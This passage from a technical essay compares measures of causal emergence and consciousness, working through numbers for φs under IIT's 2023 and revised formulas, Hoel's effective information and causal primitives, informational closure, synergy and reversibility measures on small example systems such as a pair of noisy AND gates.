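Selectivity accounts for a factor of less than three in the gain. It rises from 0.335 to 0.911 because the macro unit merges three earlier states that were almost equally likely. The remaining factor of more than 50 comes from a change in what the researcher cuts. At the micro grain, the researcher cuts the connections between A and B, which hardly matter when both gates are off. At the macro grain, those connections are inside the unit, so the researcher doesn't cut them.

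The rule about cuts therefore largely determines the size of the macro advantage. If the researcher kept the current φs formula but cut between A and B even at the macro grain, as the 2018 rules allowed, the macro unit would score about 0.022, which is still about four times the pair's score. The safeguard that replaced those cuts is easy to pass here. A and B qualify as a unit with a φs of only 0.005 because each gate alone scores zero.

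### Four units in two pairs

In Marshall and colleagues' example of coarse-graining, four units form a square, with A and B in one row and C and D in the other. All four are currently off. Each unit has a 5 per cent baseline chance of being on at the next step. That chance rises by 80 percentage points if both units in the other row are on, by 10 points if its neighbour in the same row is on, and by 1 point if the unit itself is on.

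The micro systems with the highest φs are the two rows, AB and CD, at 0.044 each. The whole square has a φs of 0.020. When all the units are off, turning one on has little effect on the opposite row, because that row responds strongly only to two units together. Cutting one unit's outputs therefore makes little difference to the square, and the cut that makes the least difference determines φs.

Each row scores higher than either of its members (0.004), so it can form a macro unit. The whole square cannot, because it scores lower than the rows inside it. Marshall and colleagues define each row as on when both its members are on. The four-step procedure then gives the following behaviour:

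| Macro state now | Probability that row AB is on next |
|---|---|
| Neither row on | 0.007 |
| Only AB on | 0.026 |
| Only CD on | 0.786 |
| Both rows on | 0.922 |

The rows now roughly copy each other. When both are off, they both stay off with probability 0.986. Cutting the connections between them lowers this probability to 0.365, because each row then receives a random signal that is on half the time. The selectivity on the cause side is 0.699, so φs is 0.699 × log₂(0.986 / 0.365) = 1.004.

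Marshall and colleagues attribute the gain to lower indeterminism and degeneracy, since grouping combines several unlikely micro states into one likely macro state. As with the AND gates, grouping also removes the weakest cuts. Once C and D are grouped, a cut can't sever C's outputs without also severing D's, and the two together have a strong effect on the opposite row. Marshall and colleagues tested only one definition of the macro states, so the highest value grouping can achieve under the 2023 formula is at least 1.004.

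### Two halves as black boxes

The example of black-boxing uses the circuit of two mirror-image halves mentioned earlier, with all eight units on. In the left half, units A and B roughly copy unit G in the right half, and C turns on if A or B is on. G is C's counterpart in the right half. The left half's fourth unit, D, receives signals from A, B and C and weakly influences A and B.

D supplies the feedback that the XOR boxes of 2018 lacked. Without this feedback, signals inside the left half would run only from A and B to C, and the half would not qualify as a unit. The left half has a φs of 0.030, more than any smaller system within it. The best micro system, made up of A, C and their two counterparts in the right half, scores higher, but it does not disqualify the left half because only part of it lies inside that half.

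Marshall and colleagues define the left half's state by C alone over two micro steps, and the right half's by G. The resulting system of two macro units scores 1.118, compared with 0.135 for the best micro system. A signal from G takes one step to reach A and B and another to reach C, so a two-step grain captures an influence that no single micro step contains. Cutting connections within a half does moderate damage, while cutting those between the halves does severe damage. At the macro grain, only the cut between the halves remains.

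### A system must leave itself alternatives

All three examples use units with some randomness. Marshall and colleagues say they chose these units so that each system would always have a range of possible next states. They left the full treatment of this requirement to later work. Mayner and colleagues built the requirement into φs.

Mayner and colleagues start with a unit that always copies its own state, like the gate Hoel used to show why researchers must intervene. An experimenter can establish that the unit's state matters. But they argue that, from its own perspective, the unit has no alternatives because it can only stay as it is, so it cannot make a difference.

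To measure alternatives, they use a quantity called intrinsic differentiation:

- differentiation = −log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of the effect state given the current state or, on the cause side, of the cause state. If *p* is 1, differentiation is zero. The revised φs is the smallest of the old φs, the cause and effect differentiation, and the cause and effect intrinsic information. A system that is certain to move to a particular next state therefore now has a φs of zero, however well integrated it is.

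Under the revision, φs is highest when a unit is only partly reliable. For a unit that keeps its state with probability *p*, the old φs rises steadily to 1 ibit as *p* approaches 1, while the revised φs peaks at 0.427 ibits when *p* is 0.744 and then falls to zero. In larger systems, intrinsic effect information peaks at lower reliability. If a system keeps its current state with probability *p* and otherwise moves to any other state at random, the peak is at a *p* of 0.5 for three units and 0.25 for ten.

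Mayner and colleagues describe their motive as conceptual. IIT requires causal power to exist for the system itself, and they argue that this makes no sense unless the system has alternatives of its own. They add that requiring alternatives fits evidence that brains operate between rigid order and randomness. That evidence is compatible with the new formula but does not test it against the old one.

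The revised φs still uses intervention to measure how much a state specifies, because it compares the current state with others that an experimenter imposes. But it ignores imposed states when measuring whether the system has alternatives. Mayner and colleagues can reply that the first quantity measures what the current state contributes, while the second measures what remains open from that state. But someone who thinks a counterfactual difference is enough for causation has no reason to accept the extra requirement.

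A system that is deterministic at the micro grain can be less predictable at a macro grain. Mayner and colleagues point out that many micro patterns can produce the same macro state and lead to different outcomes, and they also mention background fluctuations as a source of unpredictability. However, a macro unit's constituents must have a φs above zero, and under the revised formula fully deterministic constituents have a φs of zero. Macro units therefore require some randomness at the micro grain, which matters for digital circuits because engineers design them to behave predictably.

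### How the revision changes the winner

Mayner and colleagues returned to the pair of AND gates. The macro unit stays off with a probability of 0.99717, so its differentiation is −log₂(0.99717) = 0.004, and its φs falls from 0.788 to 0.004. The two gates at the micro grain are less predictable, with a differentiation of 0.148, so their φs stays at 0.005 and the micro grain now wins.

The result depends on how noisy the gates are. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise parameter, which is 0.05 in the original example, and report that the macro unit wins only above 0.096. Working through their formulas by hand gives a lower threshold of about 0.056. Both values are above 0.05, so the macro unit loses in the original example. At 0.1, the macro unit scores 0.015 and the pair scores 0.005.

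Reliability had been one of the main advantages of macro units, but the revised formula penalises units that are too reliable. This penalty does not always change which units form the complex. In a six-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues had analysed earlier, the new requirement lowers φs when the units are very reliable, but the complex still includes all six.

The revision does not rule out a macro winner for the AND gates either. Mayner and colleagues kept the old definition of the macro unit, which is on when both gates are on. Marshall and colleagues had chosen that definition because it scored highest under the old formula. IIT requires a search over all definitions, and a different one scores highest under the new formula. Under that definition, the macro unit is on when at least one gate is on, so it is off only when both are off, and it stays off with a probability of 0.9025.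 Its differentiation is then 0.148, which is also its revised φs and is far above the pair's 0.005.

Applying the published formulas to the four-unit square gives the same pattern (all values in ibits):

| | AND gates, 2023 formula | AND gates, revised | Square, 2023 formula | Square, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best micro system | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Macro units on if both constituents are on | 0.788 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0.020 |
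| Macro units on if at least one constituent is on | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

In both systems, the micro grain beats the original macro units under the revised formula, but a macro grain still wins once the search includes other definitions. The revised formula therefore changes the definition of the macro state, which in IIT determines which physical changes a subject would experience. Suppose both AND gates are off and A switches on by itself. Under the 2023 formula, the winning macro unit stays off and the experience does not change, whereas under the revised formula, the winning macro unit turns on and the experience changes.

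## The case that coarse scales can carry more causal information

IIT is a theory of consciousness, so it compares grains by how far a system acts as a whole. The original 2013 theory of causal emergence does not depend on any view about consciousness and applies to any system with a transition probability matrix, such as a circuit or a gene network.

Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, his doctoral thesis, reprints the 2013 paper. In it, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept Kim's premise that causation in a system happens at only one level at a time, but they turn it against him. If causal interactions are stronger at a macro level, they argue, that level excludes the micro level. (Hoel dropped this premise in his later multi-scale theory.)

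In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel called the theory a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". On this view, Romeo's desires could be real causes of his actions rather than a rough summary of what his atoms do.

### Effective information

The theory measures causal strength with effective information (EI). Tononi and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns introduced EI in 2003 to measure how strongly one part of a system influences another, and the 2013 paper applies it to a system's influence on itself. A researcher sets the system to each of its *n* states equally often and records what follows. The effect information of a state *s* is how far the probabilities of the next states *e* after *s* differ from their average over all starting states:

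- effect information of *s* = sum over all *e* of p(*e* given *s*) × log₂ [p(*e* given *s*) / p(*e*)]
- EI = average effect information of the *n* states

EI is highest, at log₂ *n* bits, when each state leads to its own unique next state. It is zero when setting the state makes no difference to what follows, as when every state leads to the same next state or is equally likely to lead to any next state.

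EI also equals the number of states, expressed in bits, multiplied by the gap between determinism and degeneracy:

- EI = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy)

Hoel illustrates the role of *n* with a light switch and a dial. The switch has two positions and the dial has 256, and each position reliably produces its own level of brightness. Both devices have a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0, but the switch's EI is 1 bit and the dial's is 8 bits. A macro description has fewer states than the micro description beneath it, so its maximum possible EI is lower.

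Causal emergence is the macro EI minus the micro EI. If the result is negative, Hoel and his co-authors call it causal reduction, and the micro level is the better causal description. The pair of AND gates from the previous sections shows slight emergence. Its EI is 2 × (0.703 − 0.349) = 0.71 bits at the micro level. Treating the pair as one unit that is on only when both gates are on gives an EI of 1 × (0.755 − 0.006) = 0.75 bits.

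### An eight-state system

The gain is larger in a system with eight states where states 1 to 7 each lead to any of states 1 to 7 with equal probability, and state 8 always leads to itself.

When a researcher sets all eight states equally often, every next state has an average probability of 1/8. States 1 to 7 each lead to any given one of those seven states with a probability of 1/7, which is barely above that average, so each has an effect information of log₂[(1/7) / (1/8)] = 0.193 bits. State 8 always leads to itself, so it has log₂[1 / (1/8)] = 3 bits.

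- micro EI = (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 = 0.54 bits

Now suppose the researcher groups states 1 to 7 into one macro state and leaves state 8 as the other. Each macro state leads to itself with probability 1, compared with an average probability of 1/2, so each has log₂[1 / (1/2)] = 1 bit.

- macro EI = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 bit

| | Eight states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Size (log₂ of the number of states) | 3 | 1 |
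| Determinism | 0.18 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0 |
| EI (bits) | 0.54 | 1 |

The causal emergence is 0.46 bits. Hoel and his co-authors calculate causal emergence as the gain from the states being more effective minus the loss from having fewer of them. The gain is (1 − 0.18) × 1 = 0.82 bits and the loss is 0.18 × (3 − 1) = 0.36 bits. The loss is small because the extra states added little causal information. Setting state 3 instead of state 5 gives the same odds for what comes next, so merging them loses no information about their effects.

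Grouping also raises how often the researcher sets state 8, from one time in eight to one time in two. Aaronson objects to this reweighting in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*.

The gap between micro and macro EI grows with the size of the system. If 1,023 states lead to one another at random and one other state leads only to itself, micro EI is about 0.01 bits, while the same two-way grouping still gives a macro EI of 1 bit.

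The merged states need not be identical. In another of Hoel's examples, states 1 to 7 still lead only to one another, but the odds differ from state to state. State 1 never leads to state 6, for instance, and state 3 never leads to state 1. Micro EI is 0.81 bits, and the two-state grouping still has a higher EI, at 1 bit.

This second example supports the macro level less clearly. Someone could keep the system out of state 6 for one step by setting it to state 1, but the macro table doesn't show this option. The description with the highest EI therefore leaves out real differences between causes. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, notes that different micro systems can share one macro system, as both eight-state examples do. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later researchers searching for the highest EI have also required macro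 states to predict micro states to a set accuracy.

### Redundancy and bursts

All of the gain in the first eight-state system comes from removing noise, but removing redundancy can also raise EI, even in a system with no noise. In the 2013 paper, six AND gates form a ring of three pairs, and both gates in each pair take their inputs from the previous pair. After one step the two gates in each pair always agree, so only 8 of the 64 possible states can follow. Determinism is 1 but degeneracy is 0.59, and EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. If each pair becomes one macro unit that is on only when both its gates are on, each unit copies the one before it. Degeneracy then falls to zero and EI rises to 3 bits.

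Grouping in time can also raise EI. In another example, two elements each respond to a burst of two spikes with a burst of their own. Looking one step ahead reveals almost no causal structure (0.16 bits). Looking two steps ahead gives 1.38 bits, and treating each two-step burst as a single event gives 2 bits.

The most brain-like example in the paper groups over both space and time. Nine elements form three groups, and a synchronous burst from one group makes the elements of another more likely to fire. At the micro grain, EI is 0.59 bits. Hoel and his co-authors then treat each group as one unit that can be inhibited, receptive or bursting, with two micro steps to each macro step, and EI rises to 3.51 bits. They compare the groups to minicolumns. But they chose the wiring so that whole-group bursts would matter. The result therefore shows that such a network is possible, but it isn't evidence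 that the cortex is one. The micro level had too many states for them to check every grouping, so they assumed from their smaller examples that this one was the best.

### When the micro level wins

Suppose a system has four states that follow a fixed cycle, in which 1 leads to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 back to 1. This is a permutation, because it rearranges the states without merging any. Determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0, and EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states.

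Grouping can only lower this value. If the researcher groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the two macro states alternate and EI is 1 bit. If the researcher groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, each macro state leads to either macro state with equal chance, and EI is zero. Even three perfectly reliable macro states would have an EI of only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Hoel's thesis includes a more practical case, a circuit in which nine simple logic gates together compute XOR. The circuit has an EI of 7.43 bits when described gate by gate, but 2 bits in the macro description, which contains only the two inputs, the XOR gate and its output. The gates are deterministic and only slightly degenerate, so a coarser description could raise EI only slightly.

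These cases limit what the theory can show about reductionism. If the lowest level of physics is deterministic and never merges two histories into one, that level has the highest possible EI and no macro level can exceed it. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics is like this. Comolatti and Hoel add that scientists mostly study open systems, where outside influences add noise, and that instruments have limited resolution. Both points support macro descriptions over the micro descriptions that scientists have, such as a table for single neurons. They do not refute a reductionist who believes that a full account of the neurons and everything acting on them would remove the noise.

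### Macro descriptions as error-correcting codes

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel argues by comparison with communication that a summary can carry more information than the thing it summarises. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the information a noisy channel transmits depends on how often the sender uses each signal. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can transmit information reliably.

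Hoel treats a system's transition table as a channel whose inputs are interventions and whose outputs are their effects. Suppose a channel has four signals. The first three get scrambled, so that each arrives as any of the three with equal chance, and the fourth always arrives intact. A sender who gives each signal its own meaning sends 2 bits at a time but loses 1.19 of them to scrambling, leaving 0.81. A sender who uses any of the first three signals to mean 0 and the fourth to mean 1 sends 1 bit at a time, and all of it arrives. With the first code, a 12-bit message takes six uses of the channel but will probably contain errors. The second code takes twelve uses to send the same message without errors.

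In this comparison, the four separate signals are the micro states and the second code is a macro description. The macro description uses the same channel at its full capacity, here 1 bit, while the micro description falls short of that capacity. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any causal model of it can reach. Causal capacity can never exceed the channel capacity, but it comes closer as researchers allow more ways of building a macro model. Besides grouping states, Hoel allows them to black-box some elements, hold others fixed, or leave out noisy states.

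The comparison also explains why noise alone does not guarantee causal emergence. Suppose a system has four states in a ring and, at each step, an even chance of staying put or moving one place on. Its micro EI is 1 bit. Grouping neighbours into two pairs lowers EI to 0.19 bits, because the next macro state is also uncertain. Every state is noisy in the same way, and Shannon's theory implies that such a channel already reaches its capacity when all its signals are used equally often. A macro description can have higher EI only if some states are noisier or more redundant than others.

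The comparison is weakest in its account of the sender, because an engineer can choose how often to use each signal but nobody chooses the states of a brain. Hoel replies that a system's surroundings can act as the sender, since regular patterns in its inputs may drive it into some states more than others. Some systems would then be naturally macro or naturally micro, depending partly on what drives them. This fits poorly with the 2013 paper, in which the grain with the highest EI is an intrinsic property of the system. If the surroundings determine the weighting of states, the same circuit could have a different best scale in a different environment.

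### Other measures of causation

To test whether causal emergence is a quirk of EI, Comolatti and Hoel examined about a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and information theory. Several were the same formula under different names. Pearl, for example, had independently arrived at measures that reduce, under certain assumptions, to those of the philosophers Ellery Eells and David Lewis and the psychologist Patricia Cheng.

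Comolatti and Hoel's main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, and it always moves from a state in one group to a state in the other. At the macro level, it is therefore a single unit that always flips between on and off. This meant they could make the micro level noisier or more degenerate without changing the macro level.

In the noisiest version, each state is equally likely to lead to any of the eight states in the other group. The table shows some of the formulas applied to one transition, with all states equally frequent.

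| Measure | What it compares | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | chance of the effect with the cause, minus its chance without | 0.07 | 1 |
| Suppes | chance of the effect with the cause, minus its overall chance | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Cheng | Eells's difference, divided by the chance of no effect without the cause | 0.07 | 1 |
| Lewis | Eells's difference, divided by the chance of the effect with the cause | 0.53 | 1 |
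| Effect information | log₂ of the effect's chance with the cause over its overall chance | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Comolatti and Hoel found some causal emergence with every measure, mostly when determinism was low and degeneracy was high. They also varied how often they set each state. Setting all states equally often can produce absurd results. If a friend forgets to water a plant and it dies, the friend's failure caused the death, but the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. Giving both possibilities equal weight makes the Queen as responsible as the friend. Comolatti and Hoel therefore prefer "local" interventions, which compare the actual state only with similar ones. They found emergence whether they used local interventions, equal weights, or the frequencies an observer would see.

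The clearest exception is average EI at observed frequencies. In the symmetric 16-state model, EI also cannot show emergence when all the states are set equally often. Each group contains half the states, so the two groups are then set equally often too, and micro EI can never fall below the macro value of 1 bit. All the measures showed emergence once Comolatti and Hoel made the groups unequal in size. Most also showed it in a network of noisy NAND gates, each of which is off only when all its inputs are on.

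Two other measures gave odd results. Lewis's measure averaged out to zero across all transitions, and a measure based on flipping one bit of the system's state showed emergence under every condition. Comolatti and Hoel doubt that the bit-flipping measure captures causation properly.

The agreement among the rest is weaker evidence than a dozen separate confirmations would be. Comolatti and Hoel show that nearly all the measures combine sufficiency and necessity, so a grouping that improves both will raise most of them together. Sufficiency is also easy to improve by grouping states, because a system in a given state is always at least as likely to enter a group of states as any one state in that group, just as rain is more likely at some point this week than on Tuesday. EI partly corrects for this by accounting for the states lost in a coarse description, which helps explain why Comolatti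 and Hoel found it the most conservative of their measures.

Their study also leaves open how to find a system's best scale. They compared one fixed grouping with the micro level instead of searching all groupings, and they assumed complete knowledge of the transition table.

### How far the theory bears on consciousness

Hoel developed the 2013 theory partly for IIT's sake. In his thesis, he asks at which scale a system can integrate the most information. The work on EI was a first step, meant to show that a causal measure can peak at a macro scale, and the 2016 work on integrated information described earlier was the second. For real brains, the 2013 paper proposes using EI to test whether minicolumns are the basic units of brain function, which is a separate question from whether they are the units of experience.

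Later claims are increasingly cautious. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, the 2022 preprint of Comolatti and Hoel's study, suggests that causal emergence "might explain the spatiotemporal scale of consciousness in the brain". In the version published in 2025, causal emergence might only "play a role" in identifying the right scale for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies experience.

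EI alone could not select IIT's grain, because it does not measure whether a system is unified. For example, suppose two switches in different cities each stay in whatever position they are in. Their joint EI is 2 bits, but their φs as a pair is zero because nothing connects them.

Even for a connected system, the revised φs and EI can be highest for different macro units. With both AND gates off, φs is highest for a macro unit that is on when at least one gate is on. The EI of that unit is only about 0.10 bits, compared with 0.71 bits for the separate gates and 0.75 bits for the unit that is on only when both gates are on.

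## The view that several scales count at once

In the 2013 theory, the relevant scale is the one with the most EI. By 2025, Hoel no longer thought that a theory of causation should pick a single scale. Brains and computers can be described at several levels, and all of these descriptions seemed valid to him. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he attributes the original search for one scale to habit. He, Albantakis and Tononi had been developing IIT, in which exclusion requires a single scale, and they carried that requirement over to a theory that didn't need it.

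Hoel also found that EI misses some cases of emergence, as it did in the symmetric 16-state model. A smaller example has eight states in two groups of four, where each state leads to any of the four states in its own group with equal chance. Treating each group as one state removes all the noise but leaves EI at 1 bit, because EI also depends on the number of states, which falls from eight to two.

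### A score that ignores the number of states

Hoel calls his replacement theory Causal Emergence 2.0. He scores each description of a system by its "causal primitives" (CP), which are sufficiency and necessity or their generalisations, determinism and degeneracy:

- CP = determinism + specificity − 1
- specificity = 1 − degeneracy

CP is therefore determinism minus degeneracy, or EI divided by log₂ *n*. In the example with two groups of four, CP rises from 0.33 to 1. The light switch and the 256-position dial both score 1.

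Hoel also gives a version of CP based on individual transitions. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the system starts in some other state. He averages each over all transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. He still recommends setting the system to each state equally often, but reports that CP can rise at a macro scale without that assumption.

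Because the score ignores the number of states, a description that keeps five reliable states and one that keeps only two can both score 1, although the second leaves out most of what the system does. Hoel deals with this by crediting a scale only with what it adds to finer scales.

### Crediting each scale with what it adds

Hoel starts with the micro states, merges them a few at a time, and credits each new description with the rise in CP over the previous one. In another of his examples, four of the eight states behave identically, and CP rises from 0.66 to 1 as he merges those four into one.

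These values fit a table in which states 1 to 4 each lead only to themselves and states 5 to 8 lead to one another with equal chance. Merging states 5 and 6 adds 0.09 to CP, including state 7 adds 0.11, and including state 8 adds 0.13. The total gain of 0.33 is the system's causal emergence. Merging state 4 into the group as well leaves CP at 1, so that coarser description adds nothing to the total.

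The credits depend on the order of merging. Hoel takes the description with the highest CP as the endpoint, or the finest of them if several tie. He then follows the longest available sequence of groupings that leads to it, allowing only groupings whose behaviour stays consistent with that of the micro states.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, avoid choosing one sequence by considering every possible grouping. There are 52 for a system of five states and 4,140 for eight. They compare each grouping with all the finer groupings that lead to it by merging:

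- credit = CP of the grouping − highest CP of any finer grouping beneath it

The groupings with positive credit form the system's "emergent hierarchy". The micro level has nothing beneath it, so its credit is its whole CP.

One of their six-state systems has a CP of 0.63 at the micro level. Merging the states into three well-chosen pairs raises CP to 0.84, while another grouping into three macro states lowers it to 0.13. The full gain of 0.21 is credited to the pairs only if no grouping in between has a CP above 0.63.

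The pair of noisy AND gates from the earlier sections is small enough to work through completely. Its four states allow 15 groupings, and five of them earn credit:

| Description | CP | Best CP of any finer description | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.354 | none | 0.354 |
| "Only A on" merged with "only B on" | 0.507 | 0.354 | 0.153 |
| "Neither on" merged with "only A on" | 0.470 | 0.354 | 0.116 |
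| "Neither on" merged with "only B on" | 0.470 | 0.354 | 0.116 |
| "Both on" against everything else | 0.749 | 0.507 | 0.242 |

The macro description selected under the 2013 theory still has the highest CP, but it no longer excludes the others. The micro level is given the most credit, because the macro description is credited only with its improvement over the best three-state description.

The credits in the table add up to 0.98, although no description scores above 0.749. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that credits need not add up to the highest possible CP. The credits are therefore not shares of a fixed total here, though they are when Hoel follows a single sequence.

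Some of the credited groupings are also hard to think of as levels of organisation. Merging "neither on" with "only A on" treats the two gates differently, though the gates behave alike. This grouping is credited because it is a step towards a better one. In the system with four identical states, each of the six ways of merging just two states is credited with 0.09.

The credit a description gets also depends on the scale the analysis starts from. Comolatti and Hoel point out that the "microscale" in this theory need not be fundamental physics. In that system, the five-state description gets a credit of 0.13 when a researcher starts from all eight states. A researcher whose instruments could distinguish only those five states would treat them as the microscale and give the five-state description a credit of 1.

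### Top-heavy and bottom-heavy systems

Jansma and Hoel classify systems by how causal contribution is distributed across scales. A system is bottom-heavy if most of the contribution comes from scales near the micro level, and top-heavy if most comes from scales near the coarsest descriptions. In other systems, the contribution peaks at intermediate scales.

Hoel's top-heavy example has a total CP of 0.41. The micro level contributes 0.14, a description with only two states contributes 0.18, and the descriptions in between together contribute the remaining 0.09. He measures how evenly the gains above the micro level are spread by converting each gain into a share of their total and calculating the entropy of the shares, which he calls emergent complexity. Emergent complexity is 1.67 bits in this system and 2.56 bits in a similar one with more structure at intermediate scales. The maximum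 is 2.58 bits for a path of six steps, the number needed to merge eight states into two.

Checking every grouping soon becomes impractical as systems grow, so for larger systems Jansma and Hoel score every possible merger of two groups and keep the few that give the highest CP. From each one, they repeatedly make the best next merger, then calculate credit only among the groupings they have visited. This method can miss a good grouping if the first mergers leading to it have low CP.

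They used it on artificial networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each connection as a possible transition. As these networks grew, new nodes were more likely to connect to nodes that already had many connections. When this tendency was weak, the networks were bottom-heavy. When it was very strong, most states led to the same few states and the networks were top-heavy. Emergent complexity was highest when the tendency was between these extremes.

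They also designed systems with only one emergent scale. The states form cycles, and at each step the system has a 20 per cent chance of staying in its current state and an 80 per cent chance of moving to the next state in the cycle. Merging part of a cycle adds nothing, but merging the whole cycle produces a state that always leads to itself. As a result, only one of 877 groupings adds anything beyond the micro level. The revised theory therefore allows a system to have a single emergent scale but doesn't require every system to have only one. All of these results concern invented systems with known transition tables.

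### Levels that predict themselves

Other researchers pick out levels by asking whether a description is self-contained. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) gives a formula for one such test, informational closure:

- I(Y′ ; X | Y) = 0

Here X is the current micro state, Y is the current macro state and Y′ is the next macro state. The formula means that someone who knows the current macro state can't predict the next one any better by also learning the micro state.

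The AND gates come very close to passing if the macro unit is on only when both gates are on. When the unit is off, its chance of turning on is between 0.25 and 0.3 per cent, whichever of the three micro states the gates are in. If all four micro states are equally likely, the micro details add about 0.00001 bits.

Many groupings can be informationally closed at once. In the earlier system, states 1 to 7 lead to one another at random and state 8 leads only to itself. All 877 groupings that keep state 8 separate, including the micro level itself, are informationally closed because states 1 to 7 are interchangeable. Merging all eight states into one also gives a closed description, since the future of a single-state description is always perfectly predictable. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* notes more generally that consistency tests admit such degenerate descriptions.

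In 2020, Chang, Biehl and colleagues built a theory of consciousness on a more demanding condition, non-trivial informational closure. A process must carry information about its environment, but once its current state is known, knowing the environment must not help predict its next state. A process can meet both requirements if its states track regularities in its environment. Chang and colleagues propose that conscious processes are those with this closure at certain coarse-grained scales. They argue that this matches experience, since people are not aware of the noisy activity of their individual neurons.

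The added condition rules out the description with only one state, which carries no information. But the condition can hold at several scales of the same brain. A theorist could choose the scale with the most non-trivial closure, but would still need to explain why the other scales are not conscious too.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues relate informational closure to two other kinds of closure in *Software in the natural world* (2024). A macro level is causally closed if someone who controls the system by intervening on its macro states does not need to know the micro details. Computational closure concerns ε-machines, models that treat two histories of a process as the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions about its future. In the system just described, the micro level's ε-machine has two states, because whether the system is in state 3 or state 5 makes no difference to its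 future. A macro level is computationally closed if merging states of the micro level's ε-machine produces the macro level's ε-machine.

According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, Rosas and colleagues showed that informational and causal closure are equivalent and that both are stricter than computational closure. Suppose a macro variable looks like a series of fair coin tosses, but the micro details would reveal each result in advance. Past tosses do not help predict future ones, so the variable's ε-machine has only one state. Merging all the states of any ε-machine, including the micro-level one, produces a one-state machine, so the variable is computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because the micro details would improve predictions of it.

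Computational closure can hold at a series of levels, each built from the one below. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a macro description is valid, not that it contributes anything. In his example with four identical states, descriptions coarser than the five-state one are still consistent with the micro level but contribute nothing. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Now published*, he makes the same objection to rival theories of emergence in general. He thinks they define good compressions rather than what macro scales add.

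The objection matters less for consciousness than for causation, because someone might think that a conscious process has to be self-contained without thinking it has to be causally stronger than its parts.

### Synergy and reversibility

In a separate 2020 paper, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues defined emergence using information decomposition. This method divides the information that several parts carry about the future into three kinds: redundant information, which more than one part provides; unique information, which only one part provides; and synergistic information, which the parts provide only together. Under their definition, a macro feature is emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no part predicts by itself.

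In a simple example, two units switch on and off at random, except that the number that are on stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. Seeing both units is enough to predict whether the next total will be odd, while seeing only one gives no information about it. Whether the total is odd or even is therefore an emergent feature, with 1 bit of predictive information if odd and even totals are equally likely at the start.

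Several features of a system might pass this test, or none might. The test compares a feature with individual parts rather than with the full micro state, so it does not rank grains against each other. Anyone who knew the state of both units could predict the next total just as well as someone who knew only whether the current total was odd.

Hoel objects that information decomposition uses mutual information, which depends on how often states occur as well as on what causes what. For example, in a ring of gates that copy one another, mutual information is lower when the starting states vary less, even though every gate still fully determines the next.

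In a 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues measure how close a system is to being reversible, meaning that you could work out its previous state from its current one. They use the singular values of the system's transition table, which measure how strongly the table preserves different contrasts between states. If every state leads to a different next state, all the singular values are 1.

An early version of Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) describes how they calculate emergence. They average the singular values above a chosen threshold, then subtract the average of all the singular values. In the earlier system of seven interchangeable states and one isolated state, two singular values are 1 and six are 0. The average of the two is 1 and the average of all eight is 0.25, so emergence is 0.75.

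The calculation avoids a search through thousands of groupings, but it does not by itself identify a level. Two large values suggest that a two-state description would work well, but they don't show which states to merge. The result can also depend on the threshold. Suppose states 1 to 7 each become slightly more likely to persist, so that the six zeros become 0.01. Emergence is still 0.74 with a threshold of 0.05, but it falls to zero with a threshold of 0.001 because all eight values then count. Hoel criticises the measure for this instability, although he uses a modified version of the method as a shortcut in his own theory.

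### Why a theory of consciousness needs a further reason

These tests can give conflicting results even for two AND gates. The table compares two ways of defining their macro unit. The φs values are for when both gates are off, and the closure value assumes that all four micro states are equally likely.

| Measure | On only when both gates are on | On when at least one gate is on |
|---|---|---|
| CP | 0.75 | 0.10 |
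| Extra predictive information in the micro details (bits) | 0.00001 | 0.48 |
| φs, 2023 formula (ibits) | 0.788 | 0.162 |
| φs, revised formula (ibits) | 0.004 | 0.148 |

The macro unit selected by IIT's revised formula scores poorly on CP and is far from informationally closed. When it is on, its next state depends heavily on whether one gate is on or both are. IIT can therefore identify a scale of consciousness that the other approaches would rule out.

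The disagreement is partly about purpose. Marshall and colleagues say that IIT is a theory of what exists from a system's own perspective, while other frameworks are meant for prediction, explanation or compression. A researcher can use all of them without contradiction. But if a brain has several causally relevant levels, listing them does not determine which one is conscious.

The credits in Causal Emergence 2.0 do not determine which level matters for consciousness. For the AND gates, the micro level has the most credit but the macro level has the highest CP, so the answer depends on which measure is used. Either choice would also require a reason to think that consciousness occurs at the level where the measure is highest. Hoel gives no such reason, because he is trying to explain how systems work rather than which of them have experiences.

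Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom requires the scale of psychology, or of the neural correlates of consciousness, to contribute significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body. The psychological scale could meet this requirement as one of several scales in the hierarchy.

Someone who accepts that several scales count could say that each causally relevant scale has its own experience, which would give a single brain many subjects. They could instead attribute one experience to the whole hierarchy, in keeping with Hoel's comparison of a single scale to a flat slice of a solid object. That would avoid multiplying subjects, but it would require explaining how contributions from neurons and from whole brain regions combine into one set of contents. They could also keep the hierarchy as an account of causation and add a separate rule for consciousness, which is close to what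 proponents of IIT do.

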